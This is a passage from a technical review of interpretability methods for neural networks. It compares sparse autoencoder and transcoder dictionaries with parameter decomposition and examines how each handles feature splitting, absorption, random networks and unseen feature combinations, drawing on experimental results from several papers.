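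If the dictionary has separate entries for blue, red, square and circle, each object needs two active features of strength 1, for a total of 2. If it has an entry for each whole object, one feature is enough. The direction for "blue square" is $(u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, and it needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the objects exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is $2\lambda$ for separate entries and about $1.41\lambda$ for whole-object entries. Training therefore favours whole-object entries, at any value of $\lambda$ that leaves some features active. One could design a method that favours separate entries, but one would have to know beforehand that they were the right answer.

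Now take objects with ten attributes, such as colour, shape and size, each with ten possible values. Separate entries need a list of 100. A list of whole objects needs $10^{10}$, about 300 times as many as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. But a dictionary can also combine the attributes in groups:

| Attributes combined in one entry | Entries needed | Active features per object | Sum of strengths |
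|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 1 | 3.2 |

Every list in the table rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the longer ones look better by the usual measures because they use fewer active features. But the longer lists complicate the description of the next layer. With separate entries, a neuron there that responds to blue has one strong connection. With groups of five, "blue" is part of 10,000 entries, and the neuron has a connection to each of them, although nothing in the network has changed. A dictionary with room for only 100 entries would have to use the separate list to rebuild every object. In this example, the smallest sufficient dictionary matches the network best, and the match gets worse as the dictionary grows.

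### Features that do not form a dictionary

In the colour-and-shape example, a suitable dictionary exists but training doesn't find it. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the main developers of the weight-based methods described below, argues that there may be no such dictionary to find.

He imagines a language model with features for a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. Fifty directions in that subspace stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a particular mix of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal in the room could affect someone with an allergy. So the model uses both animals and attributes as variables.

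A smaller version shows why they can't all be entries in one dictionary. Let $s$ and $f$ be directions of length 1 for size and furriness, at right angles, and let the direction for "mammoth" be $m = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$. When a text mentions a mammoth, the activation is $m$, and circuits that read along $m$, $s$ and $f$ get 1, 0.8 and 0.6. A dictionary with these numbers as its strengths would rebuild

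$$1\,m + 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f = 2m$$

which is twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the total, but the mammoth feature then has strength 0.5 where the circuit reads 1. In a graph of features, the mammoth circuit would appear to get half of its input from the mammoth feature and the rest from size and furriness, since $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 1$. In the full example, every animal circuit would have connections to the fifty attributes, and every attribute circuit to the thousand animals. Listing only the animals makes the animal circuits easy to read and turns the attribute circuits into a tangle, and listing only the attributes does the reverse.

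Some readers objected that if attributes fully determine an animal, they are the real units, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination. A model that represents animals this way couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. To do so, it would need a direction that means "elephant" whatever the animal looks like, and then an ordinary dictionary of animals and attributes should work. Bushnaq replied that calling the attributes the units doesn't make the elephant circuits any easier to read. He compared this to a description in terms of neurons, which would be correct but unreadable. He thought the problem would remain even if each animal also had its own random direction in another fifty dimensions, but he wanted to check this.

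Another reader imagined training the model further on the Scrabble score of each animal's name. The new circuits would respond to a slightly different mix of attributes than the old ones, so they would no longer all share a single representation of an elephant. Bushnaq answered that the same could happen in a model with a separate direction for each animal.

Bushnaq guesses that trained models are often like the example, because he sees no reason why the many circuits in a language model should all use the same set of directions. Nobody in this exchange measured how often this happens.

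### Interpretable features in random networks

If SAEs mostly describe the activations, they should find features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on several random versions. One version had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case keeping the trained embeddings. In a control, the model kept its trained weights but every token got a new random embedding each time it occurred.

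The group sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores and similar measures of reconstruction, while the control scored near chance. Trained networks differed more from random ones among the smaller models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

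A likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. If a word has a fixed embedding, random layers will turn it into a recognizable vector, and an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, but the random networks showed no such trend.

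So the SAEs did find different things in the trained networks, but the usual scores didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. But their result means an accurate description of when a feature is active is poor evidence that the network learned the feature or uses it.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the activations as a starting point. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and looks for components that add up to it:

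$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

There are endless ways to split a vector, so the method needs criteria. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed these:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Each component is simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads the activation along one direction and writes its result along another.

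The second criterion assumes that a network uses only some of its machinery on any one input. If some part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part should change the output on texts that require the fact but not on other texts. This should hold even if the fact is spread over many neurons in several layers.

The toy network from the first section, which squeezes five features through two dimensions, shows how this works. Its matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. When only feature 3 is active, the network uses only column 3. The natural components are therefore five rank-one matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them. Braun and colleagues' method found components whose directions matched these columns almost exactly, with an average cosine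 similarity of 0.998, though the components were about 10% too short. In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons approximated 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function.

A transcoder can keep adding narrower features as it gets larger, but a parameter decomposition has less freedom because its components must sum to the model's weights. Braun and colleagues give the example of a layer that applies a single linear map to language data. A transcoder could describe it with more and finer features, while the decomposition should settle on one component. In the colour-and-shape example, if the next layer reads colour and shape with separate parts of its weights, the decomposition should find those parts however many combinations the data contain. Since components don't have to add up to the activations, some could read "elephant" and others "furry" in the same layer, as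 Bushnaq wants in his animal example.

Braun and colleagues reverse the usual definition of a feature by suggesting that it is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. They describe components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm". But their method was practical only for toy networks. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on settings such as the number of active components.

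### Checking that the other components are unnecessary

A cheaper method came a few months later, from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

where piece $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For each piece, a small additional network estimates a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. During training, the method multiplies the piece by

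$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c$$

with $r_c$ chosen at random between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, and a piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. The output has to stay close to the original all the same, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

The random strengths rule out a kind of cheating. Suppose a network just doubles its input, so its only weight is 2, and someone splits this weight into 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 2. They could claim that the first piece handles input A and the second handles input B, and the network would still give the right answer on each input with the other pieces removed. But if the second piece is restored on input A without the −2, the network multiplies by 4. On a larger scale, the same trick could give every text in a sample its own component, with one more to cancel the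 excess. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this method to a two-layer transformer trained on a simple induction task, where the model must copy the token that followed an earlier marker. (This is Logan Smith, not the Lewis Smith of the previous section.) The method found one piece in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix, and eleven in the second layer's value matrix, which has to carry the identity of the copied token. The step that determines where the head attends therefore has its own entry, which it would not have in a dictionary of activations. The task is easier than general induction because the marker signals what to copy, so the head doesn't need to compare arbitrary words.

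They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Together the sentences needed 96 pieces. Suppressing one piece that was active only on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and hardly affected the basketball sentence. The model could still name Tiger Woods when prompted for golf's most famous athlete, so the piece seems to help it get from the athlete to the sport but not from the sport to the athlete. Because it covers only two sentences, this result is more a demonstration of the method than a decomposition of the model.

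### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version of the method doesn't only give supposedly unnecessary pieces random strengths. It also searches for the strengths that would damage the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. It penalizes pieces that are active often, because otherwise one rank-one piece can serve two unrelated functions.

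The decomposition has 38,912 pieces for 24 matrices, but only about 10,000 of them are ever noticeably important. On average, the model needs 205 at each token position. To check how much of the model's ability the pieces preserve, the group ran it with different sets of them and measured the loss (lower is better). They also report how far into its training the original model reached the same loss.

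| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means that the model gives the correct token about 20% less probability on a typical prediction. That is fairly good for a description that leaves out 98% of the active pieces, but the model had reached the same loss about an eighth of the way through its training.

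The damaging strengths are a more serious problem. After 20 steps of searching for them, the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the original ones was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. Evidently the model can't do without some combinations of "unnecessary" pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can also exploit tiny amounts of noise in circuits that play no real part. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

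They then compared the decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active units, the decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whichever of three ways they used to count the units. But they had trained the decomposition to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained and tested all the methods on the same range of objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead. It still did reasonably well on objectives it had not been trained on, while the transcoders tended to do well only on the objectives they had been trained on.

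The difference was clearer when the group varied the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times as many. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 10,000 above), while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This supports the argument that components can't split without limit, at least in a model this small.

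The pieces also seem about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Given several texts on which a piece matters and one on which it doesn't, a language model picked out the odd one about as well as it did for ordinary transcoders. Given the random-transformer result, such scores are weak evidence. Changing the pieces gives better evidence. The group took a piece that is important at the start of emoticons and redirected its output to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and the group says it chose an easy case.

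Attention is where the method adds most to what dictionaries can do. Each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

$$S_{ts} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\left(u_c^\top R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}\right)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)$$

The matrix $R_{t-s}$ accounts for the distance between the two positions, which the feature-based expansion of Kamath and colleagues leaves out. One attention layer uses only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which form 720 possible pairs. A single pair accounts for most of the attention to the previous few tokens in several heads. Removing that pair's contribution made attention to recent tokens collapse in all of those heads, which is good evidence that the head was the wrong unit of explanation for this behaviour.

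Both pieces in that pair are important on nearly every token. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of its authors conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. The criteria favor splitting only when it leaves some pieces unused.

### What the graphs leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs with pieces of weights as the nodes. Under the heading "Explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs", they point out that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. The graph shows how strongly one node influences another, but a computational graph would also give the function that relates them.

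Recall the earlier example of a neuron that a program-code feature can switch off. The graph for a news story has an edge from surnames, but it doesn't show that a strong enough code feature would cut that edge. The graph would still not show this if its units were pieces of weights instead of features.

Even the choice of nodes depends on how the removed pieces are treated. In a mathematical text with an open angle bracket, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.55. When the group removed everything it could at once, 14 pieces were enough to predict the bracket. But those 14 fail completely when some of the removed pieces are restored at damaging strengths. A graph that withstands this has 162 pieces, for a slightly shorter version of the text. The small graph includes some of the main pathways but gives a very incomplete account of the computation.

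### A finite list of mechanisms

Parameter decomposition also produces a finite list of pieces. The pieces and a small remainder add up exactly to the model's weights, so together they reproduce the model's behaviour on every text, which no dictionary of activations can do. The file of weights does that too, but it is not an explanation. The explanation comes from picking the 200 or so pieces that matter at a given position, and the network that estimates their importance learned to do so from a sample of texts.

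The entries are closer to operations than to values, but a list of operations can itself be a list of cases. In the earlier example with invented words, the induction head compares words with the matrix $10\,P^\top$. If the word embeddings $u(w)$ are at right angles and span the whole space, then

$$10\,P^\top = \sum_w 10\; u(w)\,\big(P\,u(w)\big)^\top$$

which is one rank-one piece per word. A text needs only the pieces for its own words, so this split meets all three criteria, although the rule they add up to is the same for every word. To recover the rule, someone would have to group the pieces again. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces into larger components, but they used it only rarely and say that they haven't tuned it carefully.

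The list also leaves out how the pieces interact in the MLP neurons. A preliminary analysis suggested that these interactions are simpler than they might have been, which the group calls encouraging but far from definitive. The group also accepts that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and adds in a footnote that one would first have to accept that large networks have separate mechanisms.

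Researchers who study weights still need to look at data. One critic of weight-based methods pointed out that someone could know exactly how a classifier's weights separate A from B and still not know whether the classifier is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. In practice, researchers label pieces of the weights by looking at the texts on which those pieces matter. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) do this even for single weights.

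Another reply to the whole argument is that an explanation doesn't have to use the model's own units. One reader of the Apollo argument wrote that it would already be a great success to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even if the dictionary only had an entry for "red square". The combined effects of "red square" and "red circle" would still show what "red" does, and it can be useful to analyse one computation at several levels. One response was that this defence works just as well for neurons, which describe the activations without any error. The reader answered that people can recognize concepts in a good dictionary but not in neurons.

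Both seem right about different uses. A monitor that watches for red squares works with either list. Adding up the effects of two entries is easy when there are only four objects, but the version with ten attributes could require adding up 10,000, so the choice of units there decides whether anyone can follow the computation. Weight-based methods may also come to offer several levels of their own. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importances with a sliding scale, so the same decomposition could give a short, rough account of a text or a longer, more accurate one.

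## Does a dictionary learned from a sample cover new inputs?

A feature dictionary depends on its training sample even more than a parameter decomposition does, because its directions don't have to add up to the network's weights. It could still cover new inputs, since language models also learn from a finite sample and handle many new texts. But how well a dictionary describes texts unlike those in its sample remains an open question.

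The three views lead to different expectations about new texts. If a large enough dictionary suffices, the activations on most new texts should be new combinations of existing entries, and the dictionary should reconstruct them about as well as it did on the sample. Where it fails, the cause should be a concept too rare to have an entry, and a larger dictionary should help. Someone who thinks a feature's meaning depends on its role would expect labels to become unreliable on unfamiliar texts. They might also expect some error to remain however large the dictionary is, because they think the model doesn't store everything as directions. On the weights view, the dictionary has picked up regularities in its sample that the network doesn't use, as in the colour-and-shape example. It should do badly when familiar properties appear in unfamiliar combinations, even though the network's mechanisms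 work as usual.

### What dictionaries miss on ordinary text

Even on ordinary text, dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. Gao and colleagues found that this error falls as the dictionary grows, but seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* to find out what the dictionaries were missing.

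They began by trying to predict the error from the activation with a single fixed matrix. To see why this is informative, suppose that a dictionary lacks an entry for a direction $d$ of length 1, which is at right angles to all the others. When that feature has strength $z$, the error contains $z\,d$. Since $z = d \cdot x$, this part of the error is

$$z\,d = (d\,d^\top)\,x$$

which is a fixed matrix times the activation. Missing features therefore tend to produce an error that a matrix can predict. If the dictionary instead gets a feature's strength wrong by an amount that depends in a complicated way on which other features are active, no matrix will predict the error well.

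On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length) could be predicted in this way. Depending on the SAE, a matrix accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a linear formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. The tokens that small SAEs reconstructed badly were mostly the ones that large SAEs also reconstructed badly.

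In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features did too. This suggests that the new features in larger dictionaries come from the predictable part. If the trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will not remove the unpredictable part.

Engels and colleagues tested what the unpredictable part might be. An SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the predictable part, and learned features that were slightly harder to interpret. Adding the unpredictable part back to the rebuilt activations improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. They think it probably contains few ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find, and may include nonlinear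 functions of such features.

The encoder could also cause errors by assigning the wrong strengths to good directions. Researchers tested this by keeping the directions and replacing the encoder with a search for better strengths on each input. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the unpredictable part hardly changed. Later work on artificial data also found that a better encoder wasn't enough, and could test this more fully because the true directions were known.

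### Familiar features in new combinations

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether dictionaries can handle combinations of features that never occurred in their training data. A small example shows why this is difficult under superposition. Take three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

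In the training data, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 occurs with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. If the activation is $(y_1, y_2)$ and the strengths are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, consider the linear reading $r = y_1 + y_2/\sqrt3$:

| Active features | Value of $r$ | Strength of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $z_1$ | $z_1$ |
| 2 and 3 | $-z_3$ | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (never in training) | $z_1 - z_3$ | $z_1$ |

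An SAE's encoder can compute $\text{ReLU}(r)$, which gives the correct strength for feature 1 on all the training data. But if features 1 and 3 occur together with strengths 0.9 and 0.6, the encoder gives 0.3 instead of 0.9. A linear probe that checks whether $r$ is above 0.5 would also be perfect on the training data and wrong on this input. No other single reading followed by a ReLU would be right for all three pairs.

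The activation still contains the answer. Here it is about (0.6, −0.52), and only features 1 and 3 can produce that vector with two positive strengths. Someone who knew the three directions could therefore recover 0.9 and 0.6 by searching for the combination that fits. Sparse coding is a general method for such searches. If $W$ contains the directions, it finds the strengths $h$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|y - W h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

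separately for each activation $y$. The search uses the directions but no other information from the training data, so it doesn't matter which features used to occur together. An SAE's encoder is faster because it replaces the search with one step, but it learned that step from the combinations in its sample.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues created artificial activations from up to 10,000 known features, with far fewer dimensions than features. In training, one chosen feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list. In the test, it occurred only with features from the second half, all of which had appeared in training without it. The task was to tell whether the chosen feature's strength was above 0.5. They then compared different dictionaries and different ways of finding the strengths:

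| Source of the directions | Source of the strengths | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The true directions | Search | About 97% correct at every size |
| Classical dictionary learning | Search | 92% correct with up to 500 features, worse with many more |
| SAE | SAE encoder | No consistent advantage over a linear probe |
| SAE | Search | Hardly any better recovery of the features than with the SAE's encoder |

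Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for strengths and improving the directions, was right 92% of the time, compared with 83% for a linear probe.

Replacing the SAE's encoder with a search made little difference, but the same search was almost perfect with the true directions. The main problem must therefore be the SAE's learned directions, many of which were far from any true one. With 100 features, the classical method needed only 1,000 examples to match the true features almost perfectly, while the SAEs remained well behind however many examples they had. But the classical method also failed with 5,000 features, where its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

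So the experiment counts against the dictionaries that SAEs learn, not the idea of a dictionary, because a fixed list of directions handled combinations that had never occurred in training, as long as it was the right list. This supports the catalogue view, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues built their data by adding up a few fixed directions, so the experiment can't show whether language models work that way. Finding the right list also remains a problem. Neither method found it when there were thousands of features, and a language model may well have millions.

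The classical method was also tested on real language models, where the true features are unknown, by using its features to classify texts, for instance by topic or by a reviewer's opinion. On Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, while SAE features and a probe on the original activations both scored 92.21%. On Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 95.79%, compared with 94.63% for the SAE and 95.62% for the probe. It beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. Its advantage over the probe is tiny, but the result shows that the method is practical for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

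These tests used new texts of the same kinds as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural language. The earlier comparison of probes for harmful intent comes closer to such a test. In that comparison, an SAE's reconstructions lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. But the topics, datasets and jailbreaks all changed together, so the result doesn't show whether new combinations were the problem.

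### A new kind of object

Withholding a whole concept is easier with image data, because each image comes with a category. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of images from ten categories, then tested how well the features could pick out each category. They combined features into rules that require several features to be active at once, and scored each rule by F1, which is 1 if the rule finds every image in the category and no others.

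With all ten categories in the training data, the best combinations reached 0.897 for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features (Top-K SAEs) and 0.752 for SAEs with a plain ReLU. A supervised linear classifier reached 0.998, but the comparison isn't fair because the classifier had labelled examples of each category and the group scored it on its training images. Its score still shows that the embeddings contained information that was hard to get from the SAE features.

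The group then removed one category, tench (a fish), from the SAEs' training data. A single feature of a Top-K SAE had picked out tench with an F1 score of 0.98, but after the removal the best combination of features reached only 0.80. For the ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. At 0.74, 94% of the images that the rule picked out were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench. The other nine categories were hardly affected.

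This is roughly what we would expect on the catalogue view. A dictionary without an entry for tench could still describe many of the images by combining entries learned from other objects, but it missed a large minority of them. Tench was also the easiest category to separate from the rest in the original embeddings, so a category that looked more like the others would probably have been harder.

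Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. They trained SAEs and classifiers on ordinary photographs, then tested the classifiers on new photographs, sketches, photographs chosen to be difficult, and artistic images. They report that SAE features improve performance on unfamiliar data. Their own figures are more mixed (the averages are simple means of the four rows above them):

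| Percentage correct | DINOv2 | with SAE | CLIP | with SAE | ResNet | with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Artistic images | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| Average | 67.6 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 29.4 |

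With DINOv2, an image model trained on varied data, the SAE improved performance on three of the four test sets but made it much worse on artistic images. With ResNet, which was trained only on the photographs in the training set, the SAE made performance worse on all four. Olson and colleagues suspect that ResNet's representations are too specialized for the features to generalize. They also didn't tune the classifiers extensively, and note that more tuning might have improved the ones without SAEs. The results at least show that an SAE doesn't always make performance on unfamiliar data worse.

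### Splitting, absorption and variation between runs

Retraining a current SAE does not reliably produce the same dictionary, and a larger dictionary does not reliably contain all the entries of a smaller one. An entry for a property is also not reliably active whenever the network represents that property. None of these failures would occur if there were one correct list of features and SAEs found it.

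As dictionaries grow, features split, like the base64 feature that became three. This is harmless if the larger dictionary is just more detailed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested that by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others resembled features the smaller SAE already had and could replace them. But some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, which suggests the larger SAE had merged them.

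The paper then describes training a second SAE on the first one's directions to see if they could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein was roughly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So the small dictionaries were incomplete, and the large ones contained entries that weren't basic units. The paper recommends choosing the size that suits the task.

*Absorption* is harder to notice than splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It was active on most such words they tried but not on "short", although the model can spell it. A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the first feature usually was, so it contributed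 a similar amount of that information. When the group removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes this. As with the blue square, one merged entry incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, and it loses no information because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four entries. When the features were independent, the SAE learned a separate entry for each. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged their directions in one entry, and the entry for the more general feature stopped activating whenever the merged entry was active.

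They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. Changing the size or the sparsity didn't get rid of it. Zhang and colleagues later measured how often it happened in other SAEs for the same model. In the widest Top-K SAEs with only 20 to 40 features active at a time, it affected 22–32% of the words whose first letter a probe could identify. With at least 160 active features, the rate was 2.4% or less. But allowing more active features tends to make them less specific. Across all the SAEs, only 5% of the features that best covered a letter matched that letter well. The feature for B, for instance, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox".

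A feature can therefore have a sensible label, pass many tests and still fail to activate on new inputs that its label covers. Even an invented word, which has no entry of its own, may not activate the general feature for its first letter, because an entry for part of the word can also absorb the letter. In one SAE, the main feature for S missed 682 words, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st". A new word could easily contain that fragment. If the property were deception instead of a first letter, someone monitoring the general feature would miss the cases that a more specific feature had absorbed.

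Different training runs also give different dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose on SAEs that learned different features from the same data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs from ten random starting points on artificial data. How well the features matched the known categories could depend substantially on the starting point, though the overall trends stayed the same. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the training activations equally well may therefore describe a new text differently, and their reconstruction scores won't show which description is closer to what the network does.

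These failures count against treating any one trained dictionary as the correct list. They don't show that no correct list exists, because SAEs also fail on artificial data that researchers made from a known list. But they do remove a possible argument for the catalogue view, since finding the same features in dictionaries of different sizes and from different runs would have been good evidence that the features belong to the network.

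### Better training

One reply is that dictionaries fail because of how researchers train them, and that better training could fix this. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this argument mathematically for SAEs and transcoders. They assume that a true list of features exists and that these features are rarely active, then ask whether training will find the list.

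Training can get stuck, as their smallest example shows. There are two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which occur one at a time with strength 1. The dictionary has two entries, and only one can be active at once. Suppose the first entry responds to both features and always outputs (½, ½), while the second entry is never active. The squared error is then

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(0-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

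for each feature, or 1 in total. One entry per feature would reduce it to zero. But (½, ½) is the best compromise for an entry that responds to both features, and making it respond slightly more or less strongly doesn't help either. The second entry gets no signal from training because it is never active. Tang and colleagues call such points spurious minima, and use them to explain why some features respond to unrelated things while others never fire.

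A better optimization method might avoid these points, but it wouldn't solve another problem Tang and colleagues describe, which is that some dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly without containing any of the true features. If several dictionaries have the same loss, no optimization method can identify the right one without further information. To provide this information, Tang and colleagues propose fixing some of the entries to known directions, which they call feature anchoring. They report that this finds considerably more of the true features in artificial data and also helps with real activations. Anchoring requires knowing some of the right directions in advance.

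Absorption needs a different remedy again, because the loss itself would have to change. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in their simple case, so a method that minimized the same loss more thoroughly would presumably produce more absorption. All of this supports the claim that training is part of the problem, but the theory assumes that a true list of features exists, so it can't be evidence that language models have one.

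A more modest solution is to train a dictionary for one subject only. Barin-Pacela and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs for medical questions and for images of diseased tissue transferred more reliably than general ones. A narrow subject may involve fewer concepts, so that a dictionary of a given size can cover a larger share of them. This could also explain why further training on chat data helped the harmful-intent probes. But a specialized dictionary covers new inputs only within its subject. Someone would have to choose the right dictionary for each text, and a text that combines subjects might not fit any of them.

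### Models with known units

These questions are hard to settle on ordinary language models because nobody knows the models' true features. To get around this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons and sets all but the eight most active to zero at each token position, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model that read descriptions of them was right 87% of the time about whether a neuron was active, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing.

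They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the MLP layers, and gave both the correct number of entries and the correct number of active features. They then found the learned direction closest to each neuron's true output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. It would be roughly 0.24 for 8,192 random directions in a space of this size. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with two other kinds of dictionary.

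The SAE rebuilt the layer's output accurately, with a normalized reconstruction error of 0.038, even though most of its directions were wrong. The transcoder may have done better because it also had to reproduce how the layer's input determines its output, which rules out some of the wrong dictionaries. This result supports the argument that activations alone don't contain enough information to find the network's units. But the model was small, and its designers forced it to be sparse, so ordinary models might not have units of this kind.

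A more decisive test would combine this model with the held-out combinations used by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Researchers could choose pairs of neurons that are sometimes active together, train the dictionary without any text where that happens, and test it on those texts. Because they would know which neurons were active, they could check whether the dictionary found the right ones instead of only measuring its reconstruction error. They could also repeat the test with the true vectors in place of the learned directions, to see whether errors come from the dictionary or from the method of finding the strengths.

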